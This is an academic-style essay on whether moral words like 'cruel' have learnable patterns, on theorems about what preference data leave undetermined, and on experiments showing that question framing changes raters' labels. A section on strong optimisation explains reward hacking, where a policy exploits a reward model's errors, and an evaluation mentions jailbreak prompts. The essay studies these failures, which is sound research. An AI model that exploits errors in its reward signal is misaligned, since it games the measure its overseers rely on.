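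McDowell was trying to remove what he saw as a prejudice, that people can use a word rationally only if a value-free classification underlies its use. He drew on Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of following a rule, in which even continuing a series of numbers depends on inclinations that people acquire when they learn the rule. McDowell thought that if arithmetic does not need a foundation that someone outside the practice could grasp, there is no reason to demand one for ethics. He did not claim to have proved that evaluative words are shapeless.

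"Cruel" and "tactful" are thick concepts, but McDowell's point also covers thin ones such as "good" and "wrong". Other philosophers have used the outsider to argue that nobody can split a thick concept into a description and an approval. Roberts shows that this argument works only against the simplest split. On that split, an act is tactful if it has some value-free property T and is good because of T, and T alone picks out all the tactful acts. On a more careful analysis, an act is tactful if it is good because of some properties to do with other people's feelings, and the analysis doesn't specify which ones. Those properties could still form a pattern, even if the outsider would be very unlikely to find it.

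A defender of shapelessness must hold that the outsider's task is impossible. Leaving a conversation without drawing attention to oneself can be tactful, but so can staying and drawing attention to oneself. Roberts thinks that on this view only case-by-case evaluation can determine which features make an act tactful. She also says there is no conclusive argument for or against shapelessness.

For machine learning, it matters whether finding a descriptive pattern in the use of moral words is unlikely or impossible. A person who gives up after fifty examples of tact has shown little about what a network could learn from a million. More data and a larger network should help if the pattern is complicated, but if there is no pattern, they would only help the network memorise the examples.

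### Whether competent speakers must have found a pattern

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, argue that moral words must follow a descriptive pattern because people can learn them. A child hears "wrong" applied to a limited number of cases, and later applies it to new ones in roughly the way other speakers do. Memorising the old cases could not explain this. Jackson, Pettit and Smith think the best explanation is that the cases have something in common, which may be enormously complex, and that the child has learned to recognise it.

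The cases can share a disjunctive, or "either-or", property. Wittgenstein observed that games seem to share no single feature and are linked by overlapping resemblances. Suppose the first two of four games share feature F1, the second and third share F2, and the third and fourth share F3. No feature is common to all four, but each game has F1, F2 or F3. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, defends shapelessness but concedes that this disjunctive property is more interesting than the trivial property of being one of those four games. The disjunction can be used to classify a fifth game, which a list of the original four cannot do.

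Disjunctions of this sort can also be easy to learn. With ten features, there are 1,023 rules of the form "has at least one of these". A learner who predicts by majority vote among the rules that fit every example so far will make at most nine mistakes, even though the things that fit the correct rule may seem to have little in common.

Jackson, Pettit and Smith add an argument from ordinary moral debate. People take it as obvious that moral words apply because of how things are, and they challenge each other on that basis. For example, someone who objects to contraception because it is unnatural has to explain why spectacles, which are also unnatural, are acceptable. If right acts had no descriptive pattern in common, it would be incredible that people applied "right" to them so consistently.

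In one of several replies that Tsu collects, Jay Garfield argues that people have limited minds, so a pattern they could learn would have to be fairly short and clear, and nobody has managed to write it down. This objection seems weak, since English speakers say "a lovely old green chair" and not "a green old lovely chair", though few of them could state the rule. But Garfield was right that Jackson and his colleagues needed to explain how anyone learns a pattern too complex to state. Neural networks now provide at least an example, since they recognise objects in photographs using millions of weights that no one can put into words.

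Jonathan Dancy appeals to the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, whose subjects identified robins as birds faster than they identified penguins. This suggests that people learn a concept from the properties of its typical members, which other members may lack. If so, speakers can use "cruel" competently without having found anything that all cruel acts share. But resemblance to a typical case is itself a pattern. A network could store a few typical cruel acts and measure how much a new act resembles them. Rosch's finding would therefore support McDowell only if the relevant resemblance could not be measured without evaluating the acts.

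John Horty's work on default reasoning suggests another account of competence. People who learn that Tweety is a bird infer that Tweety flies, and they withdraw the conclusion if Tweety turns out to be a penguin. Moral judgment often works this way, as Jackson, Pettit and Smith's own example shows. We learn that someone broke a promise and judge the act wrong. Then we learn that breaking it saved a life and judge the act right, until we hear that many more people died as a result. Tsu is right that a generalisation with exceptions is not something that all the cases have in common, but a reward model does not need a common feature. It can learn the default along with its exceptions, provided the exceptions are orderly enough.

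McDowell argues instead that speakers agree because they share what Wittgenstein called a form of life, including a sense of what is funny, what is outrageous and what resembles what. Tsu describes an elderly Chinese man who dresses in colourful costumes and dances for his aged parents. Chinese onlookers recognise this as filial piety, but a foreigner might watch several such performances, notice everything they have in common, and still not know why the word applies. On this view, the unity lies in how people respond to the acts, not in the acts themselves.

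Tsu also questions whether things must be alike for people to apply the same word to them consistently. People apply "jade" to both jadeite and nephrite, minerals with different structures and chemical compositions. Tsu regards the shared property of being "jadeite or nephrite" as too trivial to refute shapelessness, just as nobody would count "either stealing or killing" as what wrong acts have in common. The example is less of a problem for a learner, because a rule that covers two kinds of stone is easy to learn. Shapelessness would be a problem only if the list of kinds were endless and the earlier entries didn't help predict the later ones.

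His best objection is that similarity depends on how it is measured. Jadeite and nephrite are alike by some measures and unlike by others, so nobody can say whether the things a word applies to share a pattern until someone specifies a measure. Learning theory supports this objection. A learner's measure of similarity is one of the assumptions that limit which rules it will consider, and without such limits it cannot generalise. Jackson, Pettit and Smith seem to be right that something limits how people extend moral words, or speakers would not agree on new cases. But the limit could come from concerns that the speakers share, and a learner without those concerns might fit the same examples and then apply the words differently to new cases.

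### Verdicts without a general rule

People may also be able to judge new cases without any general rule. Moral particularists think that good moral judgment does not depend on principles, while generalists think it does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, the strongest defensible version of particularism is the cautious view that there may be some moral principles, but that they are at best crutches, which a morally sensitive person would not need. Particularism about principles does not entail that the same consideration can count for an act in one case and against it in another, and philosophers have held each view without the other.

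Gilbert Harman and Sanjeev Kulkarni think that transduction, a machine learning method developed by Vapnik, may provide an account of one sort of particularism. In ordinary induction, a learner uses labelled cases to find a general rule and then applies the rule to new cases. In transduction, the learner also uses information about which new cases have come up, and it classifies them without first settling on a rule for all possible cases.

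Suppose each teasing remark has a severity between 0 and 10. Raters have labelled a remark at 0 harmless and a remark at 10 cruel, and there are unlabelled remarks at 1, 2, 4, 6 and 9. An inductive learner might draw the line at 5, halfway between the labelled remarks, and so call the remark at 6 cruel. A transductive learner might draw it in the widest gap between the remarks people have made, which is between 6 and 9. It would then call the remark at 6 harmless and the one at 9 cruel, and it wouldn't need to classify a remark at 7.5, because nobody has made one.

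Transductive methods can be more accurate than inductive ones, which suggests that a moral verdict can be reasonable even if the judge has not first accepted a general principle, even tacitly. Whether people reason this way is a difficult empirical question. But the method gives little support to shapelessness, because it works only if remarks of similar severity tend to deserve the same label, which is a descriptive pattern. If cruelty had no descriptive shape, the gap between 6 and 9 would not be evidence about which label a remark deserves.

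A reward model is not transductive, because once it is trained, its fixed weights determine a score for every possible text, including texts that nobody will ever write. The weights therefore encode a general rule, whether or not anyone could state it as a principle.

### Complicated patterns and missing patterns

Much of the evidence for shapelessness consists of failed attempts to say what cruel or kind acts have in common. Väyrynen objects that shapelessness is a claim about what is possible in principle. If the acts follow a pattern too complex for language or thought to capture, the concept has a shape that people cannot state, and one would still expect their definitions to fail. The strongest conclusion he has seen anyone explicitly defend is that evaluative words are shapeless for all we know, and he replies that, for all we know, these words do have shapes.

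Väyrynen also argues that shapelessness, if it is real, is not special to evaluation. It seems impossible to say exactly which things are painful without relying on an understanding of "painful", yet he does not count that word as evaluative. Even "horse" and "red" are hard to define in other terms. In biology, the body may develop normally after researchers knock out a gene, because other genes do the same job, while removing a particular group of cells disrupts development. Biologists' words for parts of the body may therefore match no single molecular pattern. On his account, the examples of cruelty show only that nobody can specify the cruel acts without using the word "cruel", which could be true whether or not the word is evaluative.

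The comparison with image recognition weakens the case against reward models. Networks recognise horses in photographs from grids of brightness values, although nobody has defined "horse" in terms of brightness. Either the word "horse" follows an extremely complicated pattern in those values, or a network can learn a word that follows no such pattern. In both cases, the difficulty of defining "cruel" is poor evidence that a network cannot learn to apply it.

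Some of the apparent disorder may come from changes of context. An old redwood is far older than an old bumblebee, but within either context "old" is simple. Väyrynen thinks that many evaluative words work like this. Suppose that in some context a person counts as selfish if she prefers a certain amount of happiness for herself to an amount at least ten units greater for others. An outsider could apply that standard without any opinion about selfishness. "Good philosopher" depends on several qualities, such as clarity, originality and rigour, but once the context fixes how much each counts, Väyrynen sees no reason why an outsider could not apply the phrase to new cases.

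This seems right within one context, but an assistant has to move between contexts. What counts as generous differs for a millionaire and a poor person, and people argue about where to set the standard, as Väyrynen allows. Settling these arguments may take the kind of judgment that McDowell thought the outsider lacked. The difficulty would then be in choosing the standard rather than applying it.

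### A language model is not an outsider

McDowell's outsider gets value-free descriptions of acts and is told which ones insiders call cruel. The learner in the 1,024-case example is in the same position, and so, roughly, are the small networks that the philosopher Marcello Guarini trained on coded descriptions of moral cases. A reward model built on a language model is in a different position because, before it processes any comparisons, the underlying model has trained on novels, court judgments, advice columns and family quarrels, in which people often call things cruel, tactful, petty or brave and argue about whether the words fit.

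The reward model therefore gets its score by weighting numbers that the language model's training on all that text has shaped, rather than a handful of value-free features. Some combination of those numbers may already track what English speakers call cruel. If so, raters' choices only have to adjust how much cruelty counts in the score, without teaching the network which acts are cruel, and a modest number of comparisons could be enough for that.

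The language model is not clearly an insider either. McDowell's insiders care about the things that give "cruel" its point, and they use the word to express that concern. Training doesn't guarantee that a language model cares about anything. The model is more like a reader who has never taken part in a community's life but has read everything its members wrote. McDowell's argument doesn't rule out that such a reader could learn the pattern. He suggested that an outsider might need the evaluative word to learn it, and a language model's training text contains that word many times.

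A reward model could therefore sort cruel acts from kind ones very well even if shapelessness is true. Its success would not show that shapelessness is false, because the model would rely on distinctions that people had already drawn by evaluating acts.

Shapelessness is a bigger problem for designs that try to do without evaluative judgments. The factual labels that Balagopalan and colleagues collected suited their codes because each code was a list of prohibited features. If "cruel" is shapeless, no list of factual questions, however long, would capture cruelty.

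A model that learns from insiders' talk can also learn their mistakes. Väyrynen notes that competent users of a word can be wrong about what it correctly applies to. People who wrote when teachers routinely beat their pupils may seldom have called it cruel, and a model trained on their texts would learn not to call it cruel either. Pretraining can pass on such value leanings before any rater has made a choice. Thick concepts also differ between cultures, so a model trained on a wide range of texts has learned from insiders of many practices, who do not always apply the same word to the same acts.

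### What would count as evidence

To test shapelessness directly, researchers would have to train a network as an outsider. They could remove evaluative words from its training text, describe acts to it in value-free terms, and label the cruel ones with a meaningless code such as "type 7". The test cases would have to be of kinds missing from the labelled examples. For instance, a network that had learned from cases of physical violence and public humiliation might have to classify the forgotten party invitation. For comparison, a second network of the same size would train on ordinary text and receive the same labels.

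If the outsider network matched competent speakers on the new kinds of cases about as closely as they match one another, it would have done what McDowell thought might be impossible, and this would be strong evidence against shapelessness, at least for cruelty. A defender of shapelessness could reply that the thesis covers all possible cases and that the pattern must break down somewhere beyond the ones tested. But the more varied the tests, the less this reply would matter to anyone who wanted to use the network.

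Evidence in favour would be harder to establish, because a single poor result might only mean that the descriptions left out something important or that the network was too small. The evidence would be stronger if the outsider network's errors on new kinds of cases stopped falling as the researchers added data and computing power, while the network trained on ordinary text reached human accuracy.

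The researchers should also run the experiment on words such as "painful" and "jade", each time removing the word and its close relatives from the training text. If the outsider network learned these words easily and failed only on evaluative ones, that would count against Väyrynen's claim that evaluative words are not special in this respect. If it also failed on "painful", he might be right, or the researchers might have removed so much text that the network could no longer learn anything subtle.

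Philosophers disagree about how much to remove. "Cruel" and "wrong" would clearly have to go, but "victim", "insult" and "betray" are harder to classify. Roberts assumes that those who think thick concepts are irreducible would count even "suffering" as evaluative. If the researchers left "suffering" in, these philosophers could say that the network had never been an outsider. If the researchers removed it, they would have to describe the kicked dog without mentioning that it suffered, and anyone might struggle to recognise cruelty from that description.

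## Formal results on what preference data leave undetermined

A network that could learn any pattern in people's choices would still have to infer their values from those choices. Someone who eats a third slice of cake may want it, or may be failing to stop. Several theorems show how much about people's values remains undetermined even with unlimited data on their choices, and how much harm a small error in a reward model can do.

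### One person's behaviour, many possible values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can learn about a person's values from behaviour alone, without knowing how rational the person is. They treat behaviour as the result of a reward function R, which assigns a value to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. If π is what the person would do in every situation, then π = p(R). They assume that the observer already knows π in full, so further observation would add nothing, and must infer R and p from it.

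The first theorem in "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) is that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. The paper models a person as a reward function R and a planner that maps R to a policy π. For every R and every π, some planner maps R to π, because a planner can ignore R and always output π. If a person had such a planner, her values would not affect her behaviour, so observing her behaviour would not reveal them.

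Suppose a woman can either tell her friend the truth about the bad novel or flatter her, and she tells the truth. At least three accounts fit:

- She always picks the action she values most, and she values truth at 1 and flattery at 0.
- She always picks the action she values least, and she values truth at 0 and flattery at 1.
- She tells the truth out of blind habit, and she values both at 0.

All three accounts predict her action perfectly. An assistant that serves her values should favour candour if she is rational and flattery if she is perfectly anti-rational. If she acts from blind habit, she has no values to serve. Observing her in other situations doesn't help. If she flatters friends whose books have already gone to press, for example, then in those cases she values flattery more than candour on the rational account, values it less on the anti-rational account, and simply has another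 habit on the third.

A preference for simple explanations gives an observer little reason to reject the anti-rational account, however absurd it seems, because all three odd accounts are almost as simple as the simplest account that fits the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Given a program for the simplest planner and reward function that fit, one short extra instruction produces π by running the planner on the reward function. A few more short instructions turn π into any of the odd accounts. For example, "give whatever she does a value of 1 and everything else 0, then pick the highest value" yields a perfectly rational person who wants exactly what she does, mistakes included.

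A short instruction can also reverse the sign of every value and make the planner pursue the opposite of what it is given. So for any sensible account of a person's values and biases, there is another that is about equally simple but has the opposite values.

This argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could contrive a language in which the correct account is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with arguments but no proof, that the sensible account is more complex than the odd ones. It would have to specify, for instance, how far an irrelevant number shifts the price people will pay for chocolate, and why it shifts the price of wine less. Their main conclusion depends only on the part they proved, that simplicity does not rule out the odd accounts.

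The theorem limits any system meant to sort cases by what people value. It does not limit the prediction of people's choices, because it assumes perfect prediction. Armstrong and Mindermann see it as an instance of Hume's gap, but the problem arises before anyone asks whether the woman's values are good.

### How little has to be assumed

People often agree when they judge each other's preferences and lapses, even though the theorem applies to human observers too. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions and think a machine that infers values will need some as well.

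The Bradley-Terry formula used in reward models already fixes the planner, the rule that links a rater's values to their choices. It treats choices as a noisy sign of value, which rules out raters who choose what they value least and raters who click from habit. As a result, anything that systematically sways raters, such as a confident tone, raises the score as if they valued it.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether weaker assumptions would be enough. They simulated agents that searched small grids for valuable squares. Some agents were short-sighted, overconfident or easily tempted. A neural network had to learn both how the agents planned and what their rewards were. The researchers assumed that each agent planned in the same way across similar grids. Since this doesn't rule out the anti-rational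 account, they also either assumed that the agents were close to optimal or gave the network the agents' rewards on some of the grids.

The researchers planned a route using the inferred values and measured how much of the available reward it collected. The share was about 86% with the near-optimal assumption, about 90% with some known rewards, and about 3% when they trained the network jointly on planning and values without either addition. Yet this last version was the best at predicting behaviour. On new grids it predicted 72% of an optimal agent's moves, compared with 64% for the version that assumed near-optimality. These were simple simulated agents, but the experiment shows that a learner can get better at predicting choices while learning almost nothing about the values behind them.

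A few judgments about particular cases might be enough. *Normative assumptions regret*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a person who receives either a sword or an iPhone and then comments on it. The comment is itself behaviour, and an anti-rational planner could produce it as easily as a rational one. But if the observer assumes that people who express regret have got something they did not want, the observer can use the comment to distinguish the two planners. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) sketches an optimistic scenario in which people label a few examples of bias and a learner works out the rest.

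Another possibility is to look inside the agent. *Normative assumptions need not be complex* describes a hypothetical program that searches an agent's code for one component that assigns numbers to histories and another that uses those numbers to choose actions. If it finds both, it reports the first as the agent's reward function. The search program can be far simpler than the values it finds. This does not contradict the theorem, which is about behaviour alone. According to the post, however, the program would find nothing in a human brain, and a version that worked on people would need many assumptions about how they think.

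*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents a theorem that when a person acts over several steps, her behaviour determines her reward function only up to an adjustment that depends on the situation, even if her planner is known to be noisily rational. For example, a walker might get all her satisfaction on reaching the library, or she might get half of it at the park on the way and lose that half if she turns back. The same route is best under both reward functions, so the ambiguity is often harmless.

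The ambiguity in preference data is more serious for people who discount the future inconsistently. Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30, but when day 30 comes, they take the $100 instead of waiting another day for the $110. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that the behaviour of such agents generally does not reveal enough about their values to determine the best course of action for them.

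Irrationality can also make an agent's preferences easier to infer, if the observer understands it. In a simulation from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational agent always takes a detour to the larger of two rewards, so its choice doesn't show whether it values the smaller one. A short-sighted agent goes for the smaller reward whenever that reward is worth anything, so an observer who knows the agent is short-sighted can tell whether it values that reward.

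### When raters differ for a reason the model cannot see

The Bradley-Terry formula treats raters as a single noisy person. But raters differ, often for reasons the reward model has no access to. One rater may assume the friend can still revise her novel, while another assumes it has gone to press. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the model's input, such as a rater's identity, her mood or the instructions she followed.

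They prove that the fitted scores rank answers by their Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the probability that a random rater prefers it to a random alternative.

Suppose there are three replies to the friend. Reply A says bluntly that the book is bad, B gently points out its main faults, and C praises it. Sixty percent of the raters rank them A, B, C, and 40 percent rank them B, C, A.

- A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% with C, an average of 0.6.
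- B wins 40% with A and 100% with C, an average of 0.7.
- C wins 40% with A and none with B, an average of 0.2.

B therefore scores highest, although most raters prefer A to B. If C's score is 0, the best-fitting scores are about 1.24 for A and 1.55 for B, and they imply the following:

| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first reply | Prediction from the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% | 42% |
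| A or C | 60% | 78% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

The predictions are all wrong, and for A and B even the direction is wrong, but each reply's average predicted win rate is correct (60% for A, for instance). Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof that these averages always match. If a reply's predicted average were too low, raising its score would improve the fit, so the averages must match at the best fit. A higher score also means a higher predicted win rate against any given opponent, so the scores rank the replies in the same order as their average win rates.

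The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and allows each reply to have any score, so neither more data nor a bigger network would correct the result. Hidden context therefore limits prediction, whereas the planner-reward theorem placed no limit on it.

The winner also depends on which replies developers compare, even if people's preferences stay the same. Against C, B's win rate is 0.4 higher than A's. Against A or B, it is 0.1 lower, if a comparison of a reply with itself counts as a tie. So if C makes up a share *c* of the replies developers draw pairs from, B comes first when 0.4*c* > 0.1(1 − *c*), or when *c* is more than a fifth. If *c* is less than a fifth, A comes first.

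Language models often produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so a few extra versions of C could change the winner. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to replies that are similar to many others. The developer has to choose how to measure similarity, which is an assumption the comparisons do not supply.

B may deserve to win, since no rater ranks it last and 40% rank A last, but the comparisons do not record how much raters care. Suppose the majority values A, B and C at 10, 9 and 0, and the minority values them at 0, 10 and 9. Then B's average value is 9.4 and A's is 6. Now suppose the majority values A, B and C at 10, 1 and 0, and the minority, which hardly cares, values them at 0, 2 and 1. A's average is still 6, but B's falls to 1.4. The raters make the same choices in both cases, so no method that relies on those choices alone could always pick the reply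 with the higher average value.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this limit in general. They also show that the scores do rank answers by average value if hidden context only adds random variation, independently and in the same way for every answer. Careless raters are therefore less of a problem than raters who disagree systematically.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate systematic disagreement with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which is slightly convenient for most users but very harmful to the students who need it. Mentioning it would produce more value on average across users. But they warn that giving extra weight to strong preferences can also be dangerous, because it gives power to the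 people with the most extreme preferences.

A developer who fits a single score has adopted, perhaps without knowing it, one way of settling disagreements rather than alternatives such as majority rule or the highest average value.

Raters who understood the rule could also exploit it. If the 60% who like A best pretended to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would fall to 0.4 and C's would rise to 0.5. A would then win with 0.6.

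Siththaranjan and colleagues found effects of hidden context in a real dataset from Anthropic, in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained on all the comparisons scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25% of the prompts, compared with under 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons. However, the harmlessness model was no better than chance at judging which answers were helpful. (Models that give each answer a range of values can flag such conflicts.)

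More informative questions can recover some of what single comparisons lose. If raters split evenly between two replies, they may all be indifferent, or half may feel strongly each way. Asking each rater twice would help distinguish these cases, because indifferent raters would often change their answer. Halpern and colleagues (2026) prove that a developer with only one comparison per rater cannot tell which reply a more egalitarian standard would favour. They also prove that two comparisons per rater are enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences, under fairly mild conditions on the form of those preferences, though the developer still has to choose which standard to apply.

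### Disagreements that no score can fit

In the three-reply example, the majority preferences rank A first, B second and C third. But majority preferences can also form a cycle, even when each rater is consistent. If a third of raters rank the replies A, B, C, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) illustrates the problem with a cycle of three two-thirds majorities. Fitting each majority requires a score gap of ln 2, or about 0.69, so the three gaps would have to add up to 3 ln 2. But the differences between any three scores add up to zero around a cycle, so no scores can fit all three majorities.

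The cycle may not arise in a reward model that represents answers crudely, because the model treats some of the answers in the cycle as identical. Dong and colleagues prove that as the representation becomes richer, the error from treating different answers as identical shrinks, while a lower bound on the error from cycles grows. In their experiments, the total error was often smallest for a medium-sized representation. Extra detail isn't harmful in itself, because a scorer could ignore it and, with unlimited data and ideal training, should fit at least as well. But the result does mean that a better representation cannot remove the error from cycles.

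Nash learning from human feedback can handle cycles because it does not give each reply a single score. It finds a mixture of replies that does at least as well as any alternative in head-to-head comparisons. In the cycle it would give each reply a third of the time, and in the earlier example it would always give A, which beats both other replies. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures how much average value a method can lose in the worst case because it learns only from comparisons. Nash learning has the best possible guarantee, and standard RLHF does worse. But even the best guarantee allows a substantial loss, because comparisons do not record how much people care.

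Real reward models also have to score every answer with one set of weights, which can make them contradict a unanimous judgment. Suppose a simple model scores replies only by how much criticism they contain, and every rater prefers one criticism to none and either to ten. With a single weight, the model must treat more criticism as always better or always worse. The comparisons involving ten criticisms have much larger differences in the amount of criticism, so the best fit treats criticism as bad and ranks no criticism above one. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem that such failures exist for a broad class of training methods when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, and later work extends it to richer models. These theorems do not show how common the failure is.

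### Small errors under strong optimisation

Developers usually test a reward model on answers like those in its training data. But the policy they train on the model's scores produces different answers, with more of whatever scores well, including answers that score well by mistake.

Suppose a reward model scores every answer at its true value of 1, except for one kind of answer that has a true value of 0 but scores 10. If the starting model gives that kind of answer once in a thousand times, the average error of the score is 10/1,000, or 0.01. Comparisons between random answers would rarely include a bad one, so the reward model would look almost perfect.

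In standard RLHF with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the ideal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(β × score) and rescales the results to sum to one. A higher β means stronger optimisation. At β = 0.5, the bad answer's share rises from 0.1% to about 8%. At β = 1, it reaches 89%, because 0.001 × e^10 is about 22, while 0.999 × e is only about 2.7. At that point, the average true value has fallen from 0.999 to about 0.11.

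*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) proves a bound that reflects this by combining the reward model's error on its training distribution with a factor that measures how far the policy has moved from that distribution. In the example, the bad answer becomes about 890 times as common, and the score's average error grows by the same factor, from 0.01 to 8.9. The bound guarantees a small error only if the policy stays close to the training data, and it does not cover answers that the data could never have contained.

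A reward model can therefore do well on a prediction test and still misrank the answers that matter after training. Developers can respond by updating the reward model as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) does this by reweighting the old comparisons towards answers the current policy gives, then retraining the reward model. This improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks. It would not correct the raters' own mistakes, because the reweighted data would still contain them.

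Another option is to stop optimising before the true reward falls. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves, under fairly general conditions, that as optimisation against an imperfect score strengthens, the true reward either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction only once. If it rises and then falls, the best place to stop is the peak. Finding the peak requires a measure of true reward other than the score, which for moral questions means someone's judgment.

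A 2022 theorem by Joar Skalse and colleagues suggests that imperfect scores are nearly always exploitable in principle. A score is unhackable if no change of policy raises it while lowering the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the theorem as saying that, if the policy can vary continuously, a non-constant score can be unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. Roughly, this is because average score and average true reward both depend linearly on how often each outcome occurs, so unless they increase in exactly the same direction, some small change raises one and lowers the other. When only finitely many policies are available, other unhackable scores exist. The theorem doesn't imply that training will find the harmful change.

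Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, give reasons to think that it often won't. They study a simplified form of the training used for language models, in which an answer's influence on each update depends on how often the model gives it. They prove that mistaken scores for sufficiently rare answers make little difference over a limited period of training. The 89% in the earlier example is the end point of ideal optimisation, and a short training run might stop long before reaching it. But the theorem's threshold for how rare an answer must be shrinks exponentially as training continues.

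Some errors in a reward model can help training. If a language model often gives a mediocre answer and seldom gives an excellent one, training on the true reward may get stuck on the mediocre answer. Scoring that answer too low can speed up learning. The usual measure of a reward model is accuracy, the share of comparisons it ranks correctly, which counts a helpful error the same as a disastrous one. Shang and colleagues tried measures that weight errors by their likely harm, and these usually predicted a language model's performance after training better than accuracy did. The correlation was still sometimes weak, so developers also need to examine the answers the trained model gives.

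## Experiments on how the question put to raters changes their answers

The formal results take raters' answers as given, but those answers depend partly on the question. Two groups of people can disagree about the same photograph of a dog because one group has to describe the dog and the other has to say whether it breaks a rule, even if the rule mentions only features that the first group described.

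### Describing a dog and judging it

Balagopalan and colleagues gave each of their four invented codes three prohibited features, any one of which was enough for a violation.

| Code | Prohibited features |
|---|---|
| Clothing in an office or school | High skin exposure; text, graphics or images; short shorts or a short skirt |
| School meals | High sugar content; a significant amount of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables |
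| Dogs in an apartment building | Large size; poor grooming; an aggressive appearance |
| Comments in an online forum | Negative remarks about sensitive characteristics such as race or religion; threats; obscene language |

Each code had 2,000 photographs or comments, and 20 people labelled every item in each condition. Raters in the factual condition answered a yes/no question about each feature, while those in the verdict condition judged whether the item violated the code and then marked the features that justified their answer. Logically, the two procedures should produce the same set of violations.

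The factual answers produced more violations under all four codes. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. Gaps in opposite directions cancel out in these averages, so the average absolute gap per item was larger, at about 10 points for clothing and comments and 20 points for meals and dogs.

Suppose 12 of the 20 factual raters (60%) say yes to at least one question about a dog, which counts as reporting a violation. With a gap of 20 points, only 8 of the 20 people in the verdict condition (40%) say the dog breaks the code. A landlord who follows the majority would ban the dog based on the factual answers but admit it based on the verdicts.

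When items were tested individually, 3.5% of comments and 37.8% of meals received significantly different labels in the two conditions, with clothing and dogs in between. The test can flag up to 5% of items by chance, so the 3.5% is weak evidence about any particular comment, although the average gap for comments was clear. Significant differences were usually more common among contested items, on which at least 20% of the factual labels disagreed, and occurred in 63% of contested meals.

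### Why people judge more leniently than they describe

One explanation is that the raters who read the code knew more about the situation. "Large" may mean something different to a person thinking about apartments. Balagopalan and colleagues therefore ran a third condition, in which raters answered the factual questions knowing their purpose but not the code. For dogs, the purpose was to find animals that "would not be out of place in small indoor spaces". The labels still differed from the verdicts. The added context did not significantly change the factual labels for meals and dogs. For comments, the share of items whose labels differed from the verdicts rose from about 4% to 10%.

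Another possible explanation is that raters who answer three questions have more chances to say yes by mistake. A rater who wrongly says yes to 5% of factual questions will flag a harmless item 14% of the time if she answers three of them (1 − 0.95³), but only 5% of the time if she answers a single question about the code. A rater who clicks at random will flag 87.5% of items with three questions and 50% with one, so if one rater in ten did this, that alone would create a gap of nearly 4 percentage points. Extra chances to say yes cannot explain everything, though, because the raters who gave verdicts also reported the individual features less often, for 11 of the 12 features, and in that comparison both groups had one chance to say yes.

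In smaller checks on parts of their data, the researchers also found that asking whether an item complied with the code, instead of whether it violated it, made no significant difference. Raters who reported the features first reached much the same verdicts as raters who gave the verdict first, so the gap does not seem to come from raters adjusting the facts to fit a verdict they have already given.

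Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that raters worry about condemning something wrongly. Calling a medium-sized dog large is only a misdescription, but saying that it breaks the code could harm its owner. The effect of this worry can be calculated. Suppose a rater thinks there is a probability *q* that the dog counts as large. Let *F* be the cost of condemning it wrongly and *M* the cost of clearing it wrongly. Condemning the dog has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*F*, and clearing it has an expected cost of *qM*. Condemning is the better choice when

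*q* > *F*/(*F* + *M*)

The threshold is 50% if the two errors are equally bad, and about 67% if wrongly condemning is twice as bad. In the second case, a rater who is 60% sure that the dog is large would describe it as large but decline to say that it breaks the code, without contradicting herself.

The size of the effect is plausible too. If raters' confidence were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, raising the threshold from 50% to 67% would lower the share of cases judged to be violations by about 17 percentage points, which is close to the gap for meals and dogs. A gap of 8 points would require a threshold of 58%, which raters would use if they considered a wrongful condemnation about 1.4 times as bad as missing a violation.

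But the even spread is only an assumption, and the study did not measure what raters thought was at stake. Meals also showed a larger gap than clothes that people were wearing, though one might expect the largest gaps where a condemnation does the most harm. Perhaps the meals included more borderline cases, since sugar is hard to see in a photograph. Researchers could test the suggestion directly by telling some raters that the owner will get a reminder and others that the dog will have to leave. If the suggestion is right, the second group should find fewer violations and describe fewer dogs as large.

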